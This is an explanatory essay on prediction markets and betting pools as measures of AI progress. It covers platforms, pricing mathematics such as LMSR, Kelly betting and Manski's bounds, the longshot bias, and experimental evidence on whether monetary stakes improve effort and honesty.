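# Betting pools and prediction markets as measures of AI progress, and why they lag behind events

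## What it means to bet on machine progress

A bet on machine progress is money staked on a claim about what computers will be able to do, usually by some date. People have made such bets since the 1960s, when the subject was mostly chess. Since the 2020s they have traded them on public exchanges, where anyone can look up the price. Even people who never bet can use the price as an estimate of how likely the claim is to come true. With prices for enough claims, one might hope to measure how fast AI is progressing.

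The argument for reading bets this way predates the exchanges. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Robin Hanson (1990) proposed "a betting pool or market on most disputed science questions". Newspapers would print the current odds, and the public would treat them as the academic consensus. Hanson was then a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute and later became an economist at George Mason University.

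He objected to the incentives in academia. Academics win publications, grants and tenure by what other insiders think of their work today, and being proved right twenty years later does little for their careers. He thought the damage was worst where science touches public policy, because reporters seek out the scientists most prone to exaggeration, each camp accuses the other of bias, and the field's honest opinion disappears from view. A bet costs the person who is wrong something, and it pays more for being right against the crowd than for going along with it.

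Hanson's example was Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. If there had been a betting market, Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1-4 odds, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance that he would be vindicated. His opponents would then have had to accept that number or bet money to lower it, because ridicule alone would not have changed it.

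Hanson's *Idea Futures*, a popular version for the futurist magazine *Extropy*, included a question about AI among those worth betting on: "When will A.I.s be bucking for my job?"

Something like his scheme happened on a small scale in 2004, when the bookmaker Ladbrokes and the magazine *New Scientist* offered odds on five scientific breakthroughs by 2010. Marginal Revolution's 2005 blog post *Gambling on Science* relays the London *Times* account. Physicists rushed to bet at 500-1 on the discovery of gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that Einstein had predicted. The odds fell to 100-1 by lunchtime, 5-1 by early afternoon and 2-1 when Ladbrokes stopped taking bets. The first detection came in September 2015, five years too late for the physicists, who lost their money even though they knew far more than the bookmaker.

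### Pools, contracts and play money

Suppose ten colleagues bet on whether an AI system will score at least 90% on a certain benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, by 31 December. Each stakes $10, three on yes and seven on no. This is a betting pool, also known as parimutuel betting. The winners share the whole $100 in proportion to their stakes, so if a system reaches 90% in time, the three who bet yes get $33.33 each. Nobody sets the odds, which follow from the stakes.

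In a prediction market, the colleagues would instead trade a contract that pays $1 if the claim comes true and nothing if it does not. Its price is whatever a buyer and a seller agree on. A price of 30 cents is usually read as a 30% chance that the claim will come true, as Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains.

Hanson's paper describes how a bank can create these contracts. The bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank risks nothing. People can then trade the coupons separately. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the temporary consensus is a 32% chance of rain.

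The practical difference between a pool and a market is that a market lets bettors sell before the bet is settled. Someone who bought the benchmark contract at 30 cents and sees it rise to 60 cents on news of a strong new model can sell that afternoon and keep the difference. In an ordinary pool the money stays in until the end, so a stake placed in January still counts toward the odds in October, even if the bettor changed their mind in March. That is a drawback when measuring something that changes quickly.

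Resolution is the decision on whether the claim came true, made under criteria set beforehand and often based on a named source, such as the benchmark's public leaderboard. Play money is site currency that nobody can cash out. Hanson was working on a play-money game, played by email for "bragging rights". It avoided the gambling laws, which as far as he could tell allowed bets on science only in Britain, but he conceded that leaving money out "makes the incentives suspect".

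Participants on a forecasting platform don't trade with each other. Each states a probability, say 30%, and is scored on how close it was once the question resolves. Some platforms' contests also offer cash prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* announced a $10,000 pool for forecasts on AI, politics and culture, with entrants ranked by the forecasts they had on record on 17 January. They could keep updating all year, but later updates counted only towards the site's own leaderboards. The prize money therefore gave them no reason to revise a forecast when a new model came out in March.

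### The platforms, and how little of the money is on AI

Two exchanges dominate real-money trading. Kalshi is an American exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket runs its main exchange outside the CFTC's oversight, using a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and has a smaller American exchange that the CFTC oversees. Pew Research Center puts trading in April 2026 at $9 billion on Polymarket's main exchange and $1.3 billion on its American one.

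Kalshi and Polymarket also settle claims differently. According to a January 2026 instalment of *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, a Kalshi employee decides whether events meet the criteria, while Polymarket leaves the decision to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winners.

Unlike the two big exchanges, Manifold uses play money and lets its users write the questions. Metaculus is a forecasting platform with no trading. According to its FAQ, it gives cash prizes and medals to the most accurate forecasters in its tournaments, and it has produced thousands of forecasts over more than ten years. Hypermind, a French company, runs forecasting contests for sponsors, in which participants compete for cash prizes without staking their own money.

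The combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to Radde's analysis for Pew, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports $123.6 billion across prediction markets for October 2026 and attributes the figure to the investment firm a16z crypto. This figure calls for some caution because Basis Desk labels the article AI-generated. It is also "notional", and volume of this kind can measure potential payouts instead of the cash traders paid, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026). By that measure, someone who buys a hundred contracts at 5 cents each spends $5 and adds $100 to the total.

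Very little of this betting is about AI. Sports bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's notional volume in the 30 days to 20 November 2026, and finance and economics together made up less than 1%, according to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*, which relays a report by *Fortune*.

The best count of AI markets comes from an analysis of both exchanges in the magazine Asterisk (2026), covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It found "some dozens" of markets tracking AI, with $25 million traded on which laboratories would have the top models on certain dates. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) counted $2.7 billion on the American midterm elections, more than a hundred times as much. The AI total must have grown since March, because a single Kalshi contract had drawn $8.7 million by mid-August, but it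 would have to grow much more to be noticeable beside the midterm total.

It is debatable whether thin trading matters. Hanson thought that even $100 on a question would be enough to produce a visible consensus and give people a reason to be honest. The Asterisk analysis, written by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs a company that builds AI forecasters, gives some reason to doubt this. It found that higher volume went with greater accuracy in markets lasting 90 days or longer, but found no significant relationship in shorter ones. If the pattern carries over to AI, thin trading does the most harm to long-dated claims, which are the ones a person would want for judging the speed of progress.

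Hanson's other hope, that the press would carry the odds, has partly come true. Kalshi has partnerships with CNN and CNBC, and Polymarket works with Dow Jones, according to IBTimes UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms*. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* that in July 2026 ChatGPT began to show Kalshi's odds on football matches.

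### The kinds of AI claim on offer

Claims about AI come in roughly three forms. One is a threshold by a date, as in the benchmark example above, where the level and deadline are fixed and people bet on whether a system will reach that level in time.

Other bets fix the achievement and leave the date open, such as when an AI system will first win a certain competition. A forecasting platform can ask people for a spread of dates, but an exchange has to split the question into yes-or-no contracts, each with its own deadline. One of Hanson's sample coupons, for example, would pay $1 if a person landed on Mars by 2020.

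Other bets are on which company leads, and these made up the $25 million in the Asterisk count. The Kalshi contract with $8.7 million bet on it is about which company will have the best AI on 31 December 2026. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), a guide in a Brazilian sports paper, gave the odds on 14 August as 66.2% for Anthropic's Claude, 14.5% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 9.4% for xAI's Grok. Kalshi settles the contract using the LM Arena ranking, which is based on visitors' choices between two anonymous answers. Asterisk objects that this rewards votes rather than performance on objective tasks, and calls the AI markets too low in quality to help anyone make a decision.

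A similar Kalshi contract uses the coding score on LiveBench, a benchmark that changes its questions regularly so that models cannot memorise the answers. In late August traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. An eight-member panel, which the report describes as experts, gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. Part of the gap may come from the rules, under which all nine contracts pay nothing if a company without a contract comes first. The panel put the chance of that at 9.5%.

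Claims about the leader have a more basic weakness as a measure of progress because they concern rank. Claude's odds could stay at 66% if every laboratory doubled its pace, or if all of them stopped work. So most of the AI money in the Asterisk count is bet on the kind of claim that is least useful for measuring how fast the field is moving.

The big questions are mostly missing too. Astral Codex Ten lists some that important disagreements depend on, such as whether scaling up current methods will lead all the way to artificial general intelligence. It notes that many such questions are long-range, conditional or hard to resolve, which sports bets are not.

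### Four things people call lag

People often complain that all these prices lag behind events. "Lag" can mean four different things here, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Information lag is the time between a laboratory knowing a result and the public learning it. For example, a company's unreleased model might pass a test in June, and the company might publish the score in September. In a hypothetical example from Hanson, Gung Ho Labs spends about $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle, and finds at most a 0.1% chance that it exceeds a certain value. The market price for that outcome is 4%. The lab keeps quiet and bets against the high mass, which lowers the price to 2.5% before anyone outside has seen the result. So a price can move during an information lag if someone who knows the result is willing and able to trade.

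Reaction lag is the time between public news and a price that fully reflects it. In the same story, Gung Ho publishes and spends a few months persuading people that the experiment is sound, and only then does the price reach 0.7%. An AI example would be a contract that still trades at 40 cents the day after a company announces the score that settles it.

Settlement lag is the time between an event and the resolution of the contract on it. A model might pass the 90% mark in March, while the contract doesn't pay out until January. In another of Hanson's invented cases, the price of a physics claim reaches 98% in 2008, although the judges are not due to rule until 2013. Dating the answer by the ruling instead of the price would put it five years late.

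Real settlements can be messier. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the voters deciding the outcome switched sides several times over one ambiguous jacket before settling on no.

Underestimation, unlike delay, means that the forecast was too low well before the event. For example, traders in January might give a 5% chance to a score that a model reaches in November. Faster news would not have helped them, because there was no news yet; they misjudged the pace of progress. Asterisk gives a possible example from outside AI. A Kalshi contract on whether Germany would pass 35,000 COVID cases in the last week of December 2021 stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved yes. One such miss is weak evidence of underestimation, since about three in every hundred events given a 3% chance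 should happen even if the forecasts are accurate. A run of misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence.

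## From stakes to a probability

The 3% for Germany's COVID cases was the price of a contract. Pools, exchanges and automated market makers produce such figures in different ways, and the meaning of the figure differs slightly between them.

### The pool

If the benchmark pool instead holds $300 on yes and $700 on no, the implied probability of yes is the yes money divided by all the money, 300/1,000 or 30%. If the operator takes no cut, a winning $1 bet pays $3.33 on yes (1,000/300) or $1.43 on no (1,000/700).

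Now suppose the operator keeps 10%. The winners share $900, and the payouts fall to $3.00 for yes and $1.29 for no. Yes still has 30% of the stakes, but the reciprocals of the payouts are 33.3% and 77.8%, which add up to 111%. Dividing each figure by that total removes the effect of the operator's cut and gives 30% and 70% again.

The cut also keeps some opinions out of the pool. At these payouts, a bet on "yes" makes money on average only if the chance of "yes" is above 33.3%, and a bet on "no" only if that chance is below 22.2%, so someone who thinks it is 28% has no reason to bet.

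Bettors don't know their payout when they bet. Another $100 on yes would raise the yes share of the pool to 400/1,100, or 36%, and reduce the yes payout to $2.75 per dollar staked (before the operator's cut), even for people who bet weeks ago.

### The exchange

On an exchange, buyers post the most they will pay and sellers the least they will accept. The order book is the list of offers that have not yet been matched. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, by Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, describes how Polymarket can also match two buyers with each other. If one person bids 60 cents for yes and another bids 40 cents for no, the exchange turns their combined $1 into one yes contract and one no contract. This is the same coupon-splitting as at Hanson's bank, except that two customers share the cost of the pair.

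Suppose the highest bid for the benchmark contract is 28 cents and the lowest offer is 32 cents. People often take the midpoint, 30 cents, as a probability of 30%. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the midpoint this way to compare AI forecasting programs with Polymarket.

A buyer then wants 250 contracts. She takes the 100 at 32 cents and 150 of those at 35 cents, for a total of $84.50. Her purchase alone raises the last traded price to 35 cents, without anyone else changing their mind, but raises the midpoint only to 31.5 cents. If other traders think she is wrong, they will offer more contracts at 32 or 33 cents and the price will fall back. If they suspect she knows something, they may leave it alone.

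The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best offer. Before her purchase it was 4 cents, and someone who thought the probability was 30% would have expected to lose money by buying at 32 or selling at 28. The order book was therefore consistent with any belief between 28% and 32%, and after her purchase with any between 28% and 35%. With a spread of 20 cents, the midpoint would be little more than a conventional choice from a 20-point range.

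Part of the spread protects market makers, who keep offers open on both sides, against traders who know more than they do. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) measured this risk using 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Informed trades moved prices more in "single-name" markets, which concern one company or person, than in broad-based ones. A contract on one laboratory's next model would presumably be a single-name market. Despite the larger price moves, spreads in single-name markets were only modestly wider, and market makers earned twice as much per contract. Bartlett's explanation is that traders bet too much on yes in markets that mostly settle no, and market makers' gains from these bets cover their losses to informed traders.

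### The automated market maker

If nobody has posted an offer, a newcomer has nobody to trade with. Hanson suggested in 1990 that a sponsor could pay for a program that always offers to buy and sell, at prices that depend only on what it has already traded. The subsidy would go to people who moved the price towards the final verdict. Hanson (2007) works out a formula for such a program in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*.

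The formula starts from a rule for paying a single forecaster who reports a probability. Her pay is a constant plus b × ln(r), where r is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred and b is a number the sponsor chooses. She maximises her expected pay by reporting what she believes. Hanson extended the rule by letting anyone replace the current report with their own. They receive the amount due on the new report and pay the amount due on the one they replaced. With b at $100, someone who moves the probability from 50% to 62.2% gains about $22 if the answer is yes and loses about $28 if it is no.

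This works out the same as buying contracts. Let y and n be the numbers of yes and no contracts the program has sold. The cost function is

cost = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and a trader pays the difference between its value after the trade and its value before. The price of yes at any moment is

price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

With b at 100 and nothing sold, the price is 50 cents. Buying 50 yes contracts costs 100 × ln(2.6487) − 100 × ln(2), or $28.09. That is about 56 cents each, because the price climbs from 50 to 62.2 cents during the purchase. If the answer is yes, the buyer collects $50 and gains $21.91, the same as under the scoring rule. Another 50 contracts would cost $33.92 and raise the price to 73.1 cents.

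A larger b makes the price harder to move. At 1,000, the first 50 contracts would cost $25.31 and raise the price only to 51.2 cents. A larger b also increases the most the sponsor can lose. From a 50% start, that is b × ln(2), or about $69 when b is 100 and $693 when b is 1,000. The number of traders doesn't affect this limit, because each trader pays off the one before. Very small trades have no spread.

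The formula also handles conditional bets. A bet that a model will pass the benchmark if its maker releases it this year doesn't change the estimated chance of a release. Hanson proves that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property. Offering bets on every combination of a set of claims needn't raise the sponsor's expected cost, although computing all the prices can become intractable.

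Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call Hanson's rule the theoretical foundation of platforms such as Polymarket. This seems to conflict with the order book Saguillo and colleagues describe, where prices come from the offers people post.

### Whose belief is the price?

A 36-cent price may or may not mean that traders think there's a 36% chance, depending on how much each of them stakes.

The Kelly rule is one way to decide how much to bet. A bettor who follows it stakes the fraction of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth. Betting everything on a favourable gamble gives the highest expected profit, but someone who keeps doing it will almost certainly go broke.

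Suppose the price is m, and a trader with wealth w believes the probability is p. If she stakes a fraction f on yes, she will have w(1 − f + f/m) if she wins and w(1 − f) if she loses. She therefore chooses f to maximise

p × ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = (p − m)/(1 − m). If her belief is below the price, she bets on no instead, and the same calculation gives a fraction of (m − p)/m.

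Dividing her stake by the price of the contract she buys gives the number of contracts. On either side it comes to w(p − m)/(m(1 − m)), where a negative number means no contracts. Each yes contract needs a no contract opposite it, so these numbers must add up to zero across all traders. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out. What remains is that the sum of w(p − m) is zero, which gives

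m = (sum of w × p) / (sum of w)

So the price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves this and several results that follow from it. If all bettors have the same wealth, the price is the plain average, a known result that *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates.

Suppose three traders have $500, $300 and $200, and estimate the probability of an event at 20%, 40% and 70% respectively. Weighting each estimate by the trader's share of the money gives a price of 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 70%, or 36%.

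| Trader | Wealth | Belief in yes | Kelly bet at 36 cents | Wealth if yes | Wealth if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | $500 | 20% | $222.22 on no | $277.78 | $625.00 |
| Moderate | $300 | 40% | $18.75 on yes | $333.33 | $281.25 |
| Enthusiast | $200 | 70% | $106.25 on yes | $388.89 | $93.75 |

The three bettors' beliefs average 43.3%, but the price is lower because the sceptic has half the money. That is reasonable if the sceptic got rich by being right. The last two columns show how money moves to whoever was closer to the outcome. If the answer is yes and the three then bet on another contract with the same beliefs as before, the price will be 46.1%. If the answer is no, it will be 30.3%.

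Beygelzimer and colleagues show that money moves between traders exactly as Bayes' rule would shift confidence among them, with their starting shares of the wealth as the prior. They also bound how much worse the price can forecast than the best trader. A forecast's score is the natural logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. Over any run of contracts, the price's total score exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share. For a trader who began with a hundredth of the money, this limit is about 4.6, however many contracts there are.

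The guarantee is much more useful over ten thousand contracts than over ten, but few contracts on AI milestones settle in any one year. Traders also bring money from elsewhere. Since most of the betting on Kalshi is on sport, someone who got rich betting on football could strongly influence the price of an AI contract without knowing anything about AI.

Caution has a similar effect. Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this multiplies their weight by the same fraction. If the enthusiast in the table staked half the Kelly amount, the price would fall from 36% to 32.2%. Her view would count for less even if she were a machine-learning researcher who knew more than the other two and disliked gambling.

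### Manski's objection

Not everyone bets by the Kelly rule, and different betting rules lead to different market prices. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) considers traders who each have a fixed budget and care only about expected profit. They bet the whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced, however small the advantage.

Under this rule the sceptic puts $500 on no and the enthusiast puts $200 on yes. The price settles at 40 cents, where the moderate sees no advantage in either side. Her money can therefore be split, with $200 on yes and $100 on no, which brings the yes bets to 40% of the total. If the enthusiast then becomes certain of yes, the wealth-weighted average belief rises from 36% to 42%, but the price stays at 40 cents because she was already betting everything she had.

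Manski's model has a very large number of traders instead of three. The price settles where the share of the money belonging to people with beliefs above the price equals the price itself. At 30 cents, 30% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 30%, and 70% to people who think it is below. The average belief could be anywhere in a wide range:

- It is lowest if the first group believes barely more than 30% and the second is sure of no. The average is then about 0.3 × 30%, or 9%.
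- It is highest if the first group is sure of yes and the second believes barely less than 30%. The average is then about 30% + 0.7 × 30%, or 51%.

In general, when the price is m, the average belief lies between m² and 2m − m². The same range applies in a betting pool that returns all the money to the bettors. It can still apply if people learn from the price, as long as nobody moves their belief so far towards the price that they switch sides of the bet.

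Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's argument something of a red herring, because the case for these markets is that prices predict events well, and Manski had not offered a better way to combine what traders know. I think that reply satisfies someone who wants a forecast, but not someone who wants to know what informed people believe, which is what Hanson hoped the odds would show.

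In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) also found that traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth produce a price equal to the average belief. They then simulated traders with more or less appetite for risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a 10-point range, the price was typically within a percentage point of the average. The difference grew as beliefs spread out and was largest at prices near $0 and $1, but it was generally very small between 20 and 80 cents. Manski's traders, who bet all their money, consistently gave the most extreme results, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz call his assumptions a worst case.

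Some evidence from real bettors and forecasters also suggests that market prices are close to average beliefs. On the eve of the 2004 American election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win. Together, these figures implied an average belief between 54% and 59%, depending on the assumptions about risk and the spread of beliefs. In a free contest, about 1,320 players per game estimated the probabilities of American football results, and market prices stayed close to their average estimate.

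The simulated price matched the average belief less closely when the beliefs came from a survey that asked Americans how likely shares were to rise by at least 10% in a year. The answers averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the price depended heavily on how cautious the traders were. If people disagree that widely about an AI milestone, the price could differ noticeably from their average belief.

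Low prices need particular care. Under Manski's assumptions, a 5-cent price means the average belief is between 0.25% and 9.75%. That range is narrow in percentage points, but it runs from one chance in 400 to almost one in ten.

### Long shots

Racetrack bettors have long paid too much for horses with long odds, which win less often than their odds imply, while favourites win more often. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias. If prediction markets have the same bias, a 5-cent price for a contract on a surprising AI result overstates the chance of that result.

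*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found the bias in data on more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Prices were informative and became more accurate as markets neared closing. But contracts below 10 cents won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive contracts earned small positive returns.

On Polymarket, the answer depends on how one counts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the end:

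- Pooling all the money, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no loss at all.
- Giving each contract equal weight, they lost 6.3 cents per dollar.
- Grouping related contracts into events and giving each event equal weight, they gained 4.1 cents.

The sign changes because long shots did worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most long-shot money. Politics and cryptocurrency showed the usual bias, but sport did not. Technology, the category where AI contracts fit most naturally, accounted for only 1.1% of the money, and its result depended on the weighting.

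These differences have little effect on the probability implied by a price. If the same return applied at every price below 10 cents, a 5-cent contract would win about 4.0%, 4.7% or 5.2% of the time under the three calculations. The correction is under a percentage point, though it matters to someone who buys thousands of such contracts.

Nobody has settled what causes the bias. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that sceptics run short of money, because betting against a 5-cent contract ties up 95 cents to win 5. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because losses on long shots were no smaller in events where Polymarket lets sellers put up less cash. A fixed group of bad gamblers doesn't explain the bias well either, since habitual buyers of long shots did about as badly as everyone else who bought them.

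According to Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, fees can add to the bias. In his model, the price equals the true probability when there are no fees or when a trading fee charges both sides equally, but generally not when there is a fee on winnings. The Polymarket losses also appeared in markets without reported fees, so fees cannot explain all of the bias. In *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, Whelan says he expects the biases to shrink over time.

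### Prices that do not add up

The probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as yes and no, must add up to 100%, but market prices sometimes imply a different total. If yes costs 45 cents and no costs 50 cents, anyone can buy both for 95 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. Hanson expected specialists to look for such mismatches and keep the odds consistent.

Saguillo and colleagues looked for price mismatches in Polymarket markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They counted only mismatches worth at least 5 cents on the dollar, at times when no contract was priced above 95 cents. They found at least one in 7,051 of 17,218 yes-or-no claims and in 662 of 1,578 markets with several rival outcomes.

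Those counts probably overstate the problem. The researchers used average prices from completed trades, carried the last price forward for up to two and a half hours, and then set the price of an untraded contract to zero. Traders may not have been able to buy at those prices. In every mismatch between yes and no, the two prices added up to less than $1, as they would if one had been wrongly set to zero.

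Traders' actual profits are better evidence. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices, with one account making $2 million. But they treated purchases within about an hour of each other as part of the same deal, so some of the profit may have come from price changes between purchases. Hanson's specialists do exist, then, but they still find many prices to correct.

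AI contracts with successive deadlines can also be checked against each other. If "by June" costs 20 cents and "by December" costs 18 cents, the prices are inconsistent, because anything that happens by June has also happened by December. Buying yes on December and no on June would cost 98 cents and pay at least $1. Saguillo and colleagues compared separate markets only when they shared an end date, so their figures exclude such mismatches.

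## Whether money at stake makes people think more carefully

The traders who profited from Polymarket's mismatched prices had to look for them, and presumably did so for the money. Hanson expected stakes to affect scientists the same way, writing that in a market on continental drift, everyone would have "a clear incentive to be careful and honest".

Care and honesty are different things, though, and money could improve a price without increasing either. People often run four effects together:

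- People with something to lose may put more effort into the question.
- They may say what they believe instead of what suits them or their side.
- Stakes may attract people who know something about the question and keep away people who don't.
- Whoever stakes more moves the price more, so the confident and the rich count for more than they would in a poll.

Money can lead people to put more effort into a question, skip questions they know nothing about, and stake more on answers they are sure of. Evidence for one of these effects is often weak evidence for another. Laboratory experiments that pay students for right answers mostly measure effort, because the students can't skip questions or choose how much to stake.

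### Effort

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing a task well. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. The sample combined studies Camerer and Hogarth already knew with every article in four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998 that varied pay. It wasn't random, and they tell readers to treat the result as an informed essay.

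Pay did help with some tasks that reward attention. In an experiment by Libby and Lipe, people studied 28 safeguards an auditor might look for in a company. Those who earned 10 cents an item, with a bonus for the top scorers, worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee and recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8. When people only had to recognise the items on a longer list, the money made little difference (16.3 against 15.8). Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska found that people's pupils widened when more money was at stake, a sign of effort, but accuracy didn't improve because people were already getting 88% right.

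In a few studies, paying people made them perform worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen showed people the grades of 20 students and asked which students had won honours. They also gave people a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid people generally used the formula and got 66% right. People earning 10 cents a trial tended to drop it and use their own judgement, and got 63% right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth expect many of the findings that pay worsens performance to be controversial. Still, someone betting on a benchmark faces much the same choice. She can extend the trend in past scores in five minutes, but having money at stake may make her feel she should try something cleverer.

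Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results by comparing thought to production, which needs capital as well as labour. Money can increase effort, the labour in this comparison, but it can't supply within an hour the skill or experience that a hard problem needs, which they call cognitive capital. A few of the experiments suggest that one session of practice helps about as much as tripling the pay, or more. Going from no pay to a little also changed behaviour more often than going from a little to a lot.

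A more dependable benefit of pay was less scatter in the answers. When pay had any effect, it often had this one, probably because fewer people answered thoughtlessly. That could matter more for a market than for a survey, because one thoughtless order in a thin market can move the price by several cents.

Almost none of those studies offered life-changing sums. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, came closer by running their experiment in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further. They offered each of 1,236 university students either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer, and the larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income. The questions were well known for misleading people. In one, 1% of the women screened have a cancer, and the test detects 80% of cases but also comes back positive for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about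 a 7.8% chance of having the cancer, because healthy women far outnumber those who have it. People tend to give much higher figures.

| Task | Time per question, $1.30 bonus | Time per question, $130 bonus | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Correct, $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | 48% |
| Disease and accident questions, in percentages | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | 8% |
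| The same questions, in numbers of people | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Logic puzzle about coloured cards | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | 14% |
| The same puzzle, about under-age drinking | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | 62% |

The money led the students to spend about 40% longer on each question, but the only statistically significant gain was in the short puzzles, where it is enough to distrust one's first answer. In another task, an irrelevant number based on the student's phone number and year of birth pulled their estimates towards it, and having $130 at stake did not weaken this effect. Enke and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is often in finding the right way to look at the problem, and that extra effort doesn't easily help with this.

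They also asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students to predict the results, and offered $100 to whoever came closest. On average, the forecasters expected the larger bonus to raise performance by about 25%, much more than it did.

This is strong evidence about how stakes affect people who think alone for a few minutes with the facts already in front of them. A trader can take months, ask people who know more, or gather new facts. Camerer and Hogarth similarly warn that laboratory studies may understate the effect of incentives on people who have time to take classes, seek advice or practise. Hanson's imaginary neutrino laboratory earned its profit by running an experiment, not by thinking harder about what everyone knew. For an AI contract, the equivalent would be to pay for access to the newest models and run the benchmark oneself, and none of these studies tests whether stakes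 make people do that.

### Honesty

The evidence on honesty comes mainly from American political surveys and is more favourable to Hanson. Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions that reflect on their parties, such as whether inflation fell under Ronald Reagan. They may believe different things, or they may be giving answers they don't believe to support their side.

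Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* by paying people for accuracy. In their first experiment, one group only answered the questions, while the other also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card and improved their chances with each right answer (account relayed in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, 2013). Across two experiments, small payments for correct answers and for admitting they didn't know sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers.

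A made-up example shows why it helps to pay for "don't know" as well as for correct answers. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and a voter gets 10 cents' worth of satisfaction from giving the one that flatters her party. She privately thinks that answer has a 30% chance of being right and an unflattering one has a 60% chance. Unpaid, she gives the flattering answer. If a correct answer pays $1, the flattering one is worth 40 cents to her (30 in expected pay plus 10 in satisfaction) and the unflattering one 60 cents, so she switches. Now take a voter who gets the same satisfaction but has no idea which answer is right, so he gives each a 20% chance. The flattering answer is worth 30 cents to him and the others 20, so he still chooses it despite the $1 offer. If "don't know" pays 33 cents, he chooses that instead. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans know little about politics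 but often recognise this.

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two nationally representative surveys on economic conditions, which people tend to describe more favourably when their own party holds the presidency. Paying people for accuracy significantly reduced the partisan differences, and so did on-screen appeals to answer accurately, which cost nothing. Payment may therefore work partly by making clear that the question is about facts, because many people treat questions about the economy as requests for an opinion. Survey instructions can also have the opposite effect. According to the paper's online appendix, the 2004 survey encouraged people to guess on all 14 questions, whereas a market lets anyone without a view stay out.

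Real money also changes what people say about themselves. In an experiment by Cummings, Harrison and Rutström that Camerer and Hogarth describe, 31% of people said they would buy a juicer, a calculator or some chocolate, but only 9% did when the purchase was real.

Company founders, critics and investors all have reasons to claim more about AI than they believe, so this effect could apply to them. But they may have more to lose by being honest than the survey respondents, who gave up very little. A founder raising money on the promise of rapid progress would not abandon that promise for a gift card, and might even bet on it as advertising.

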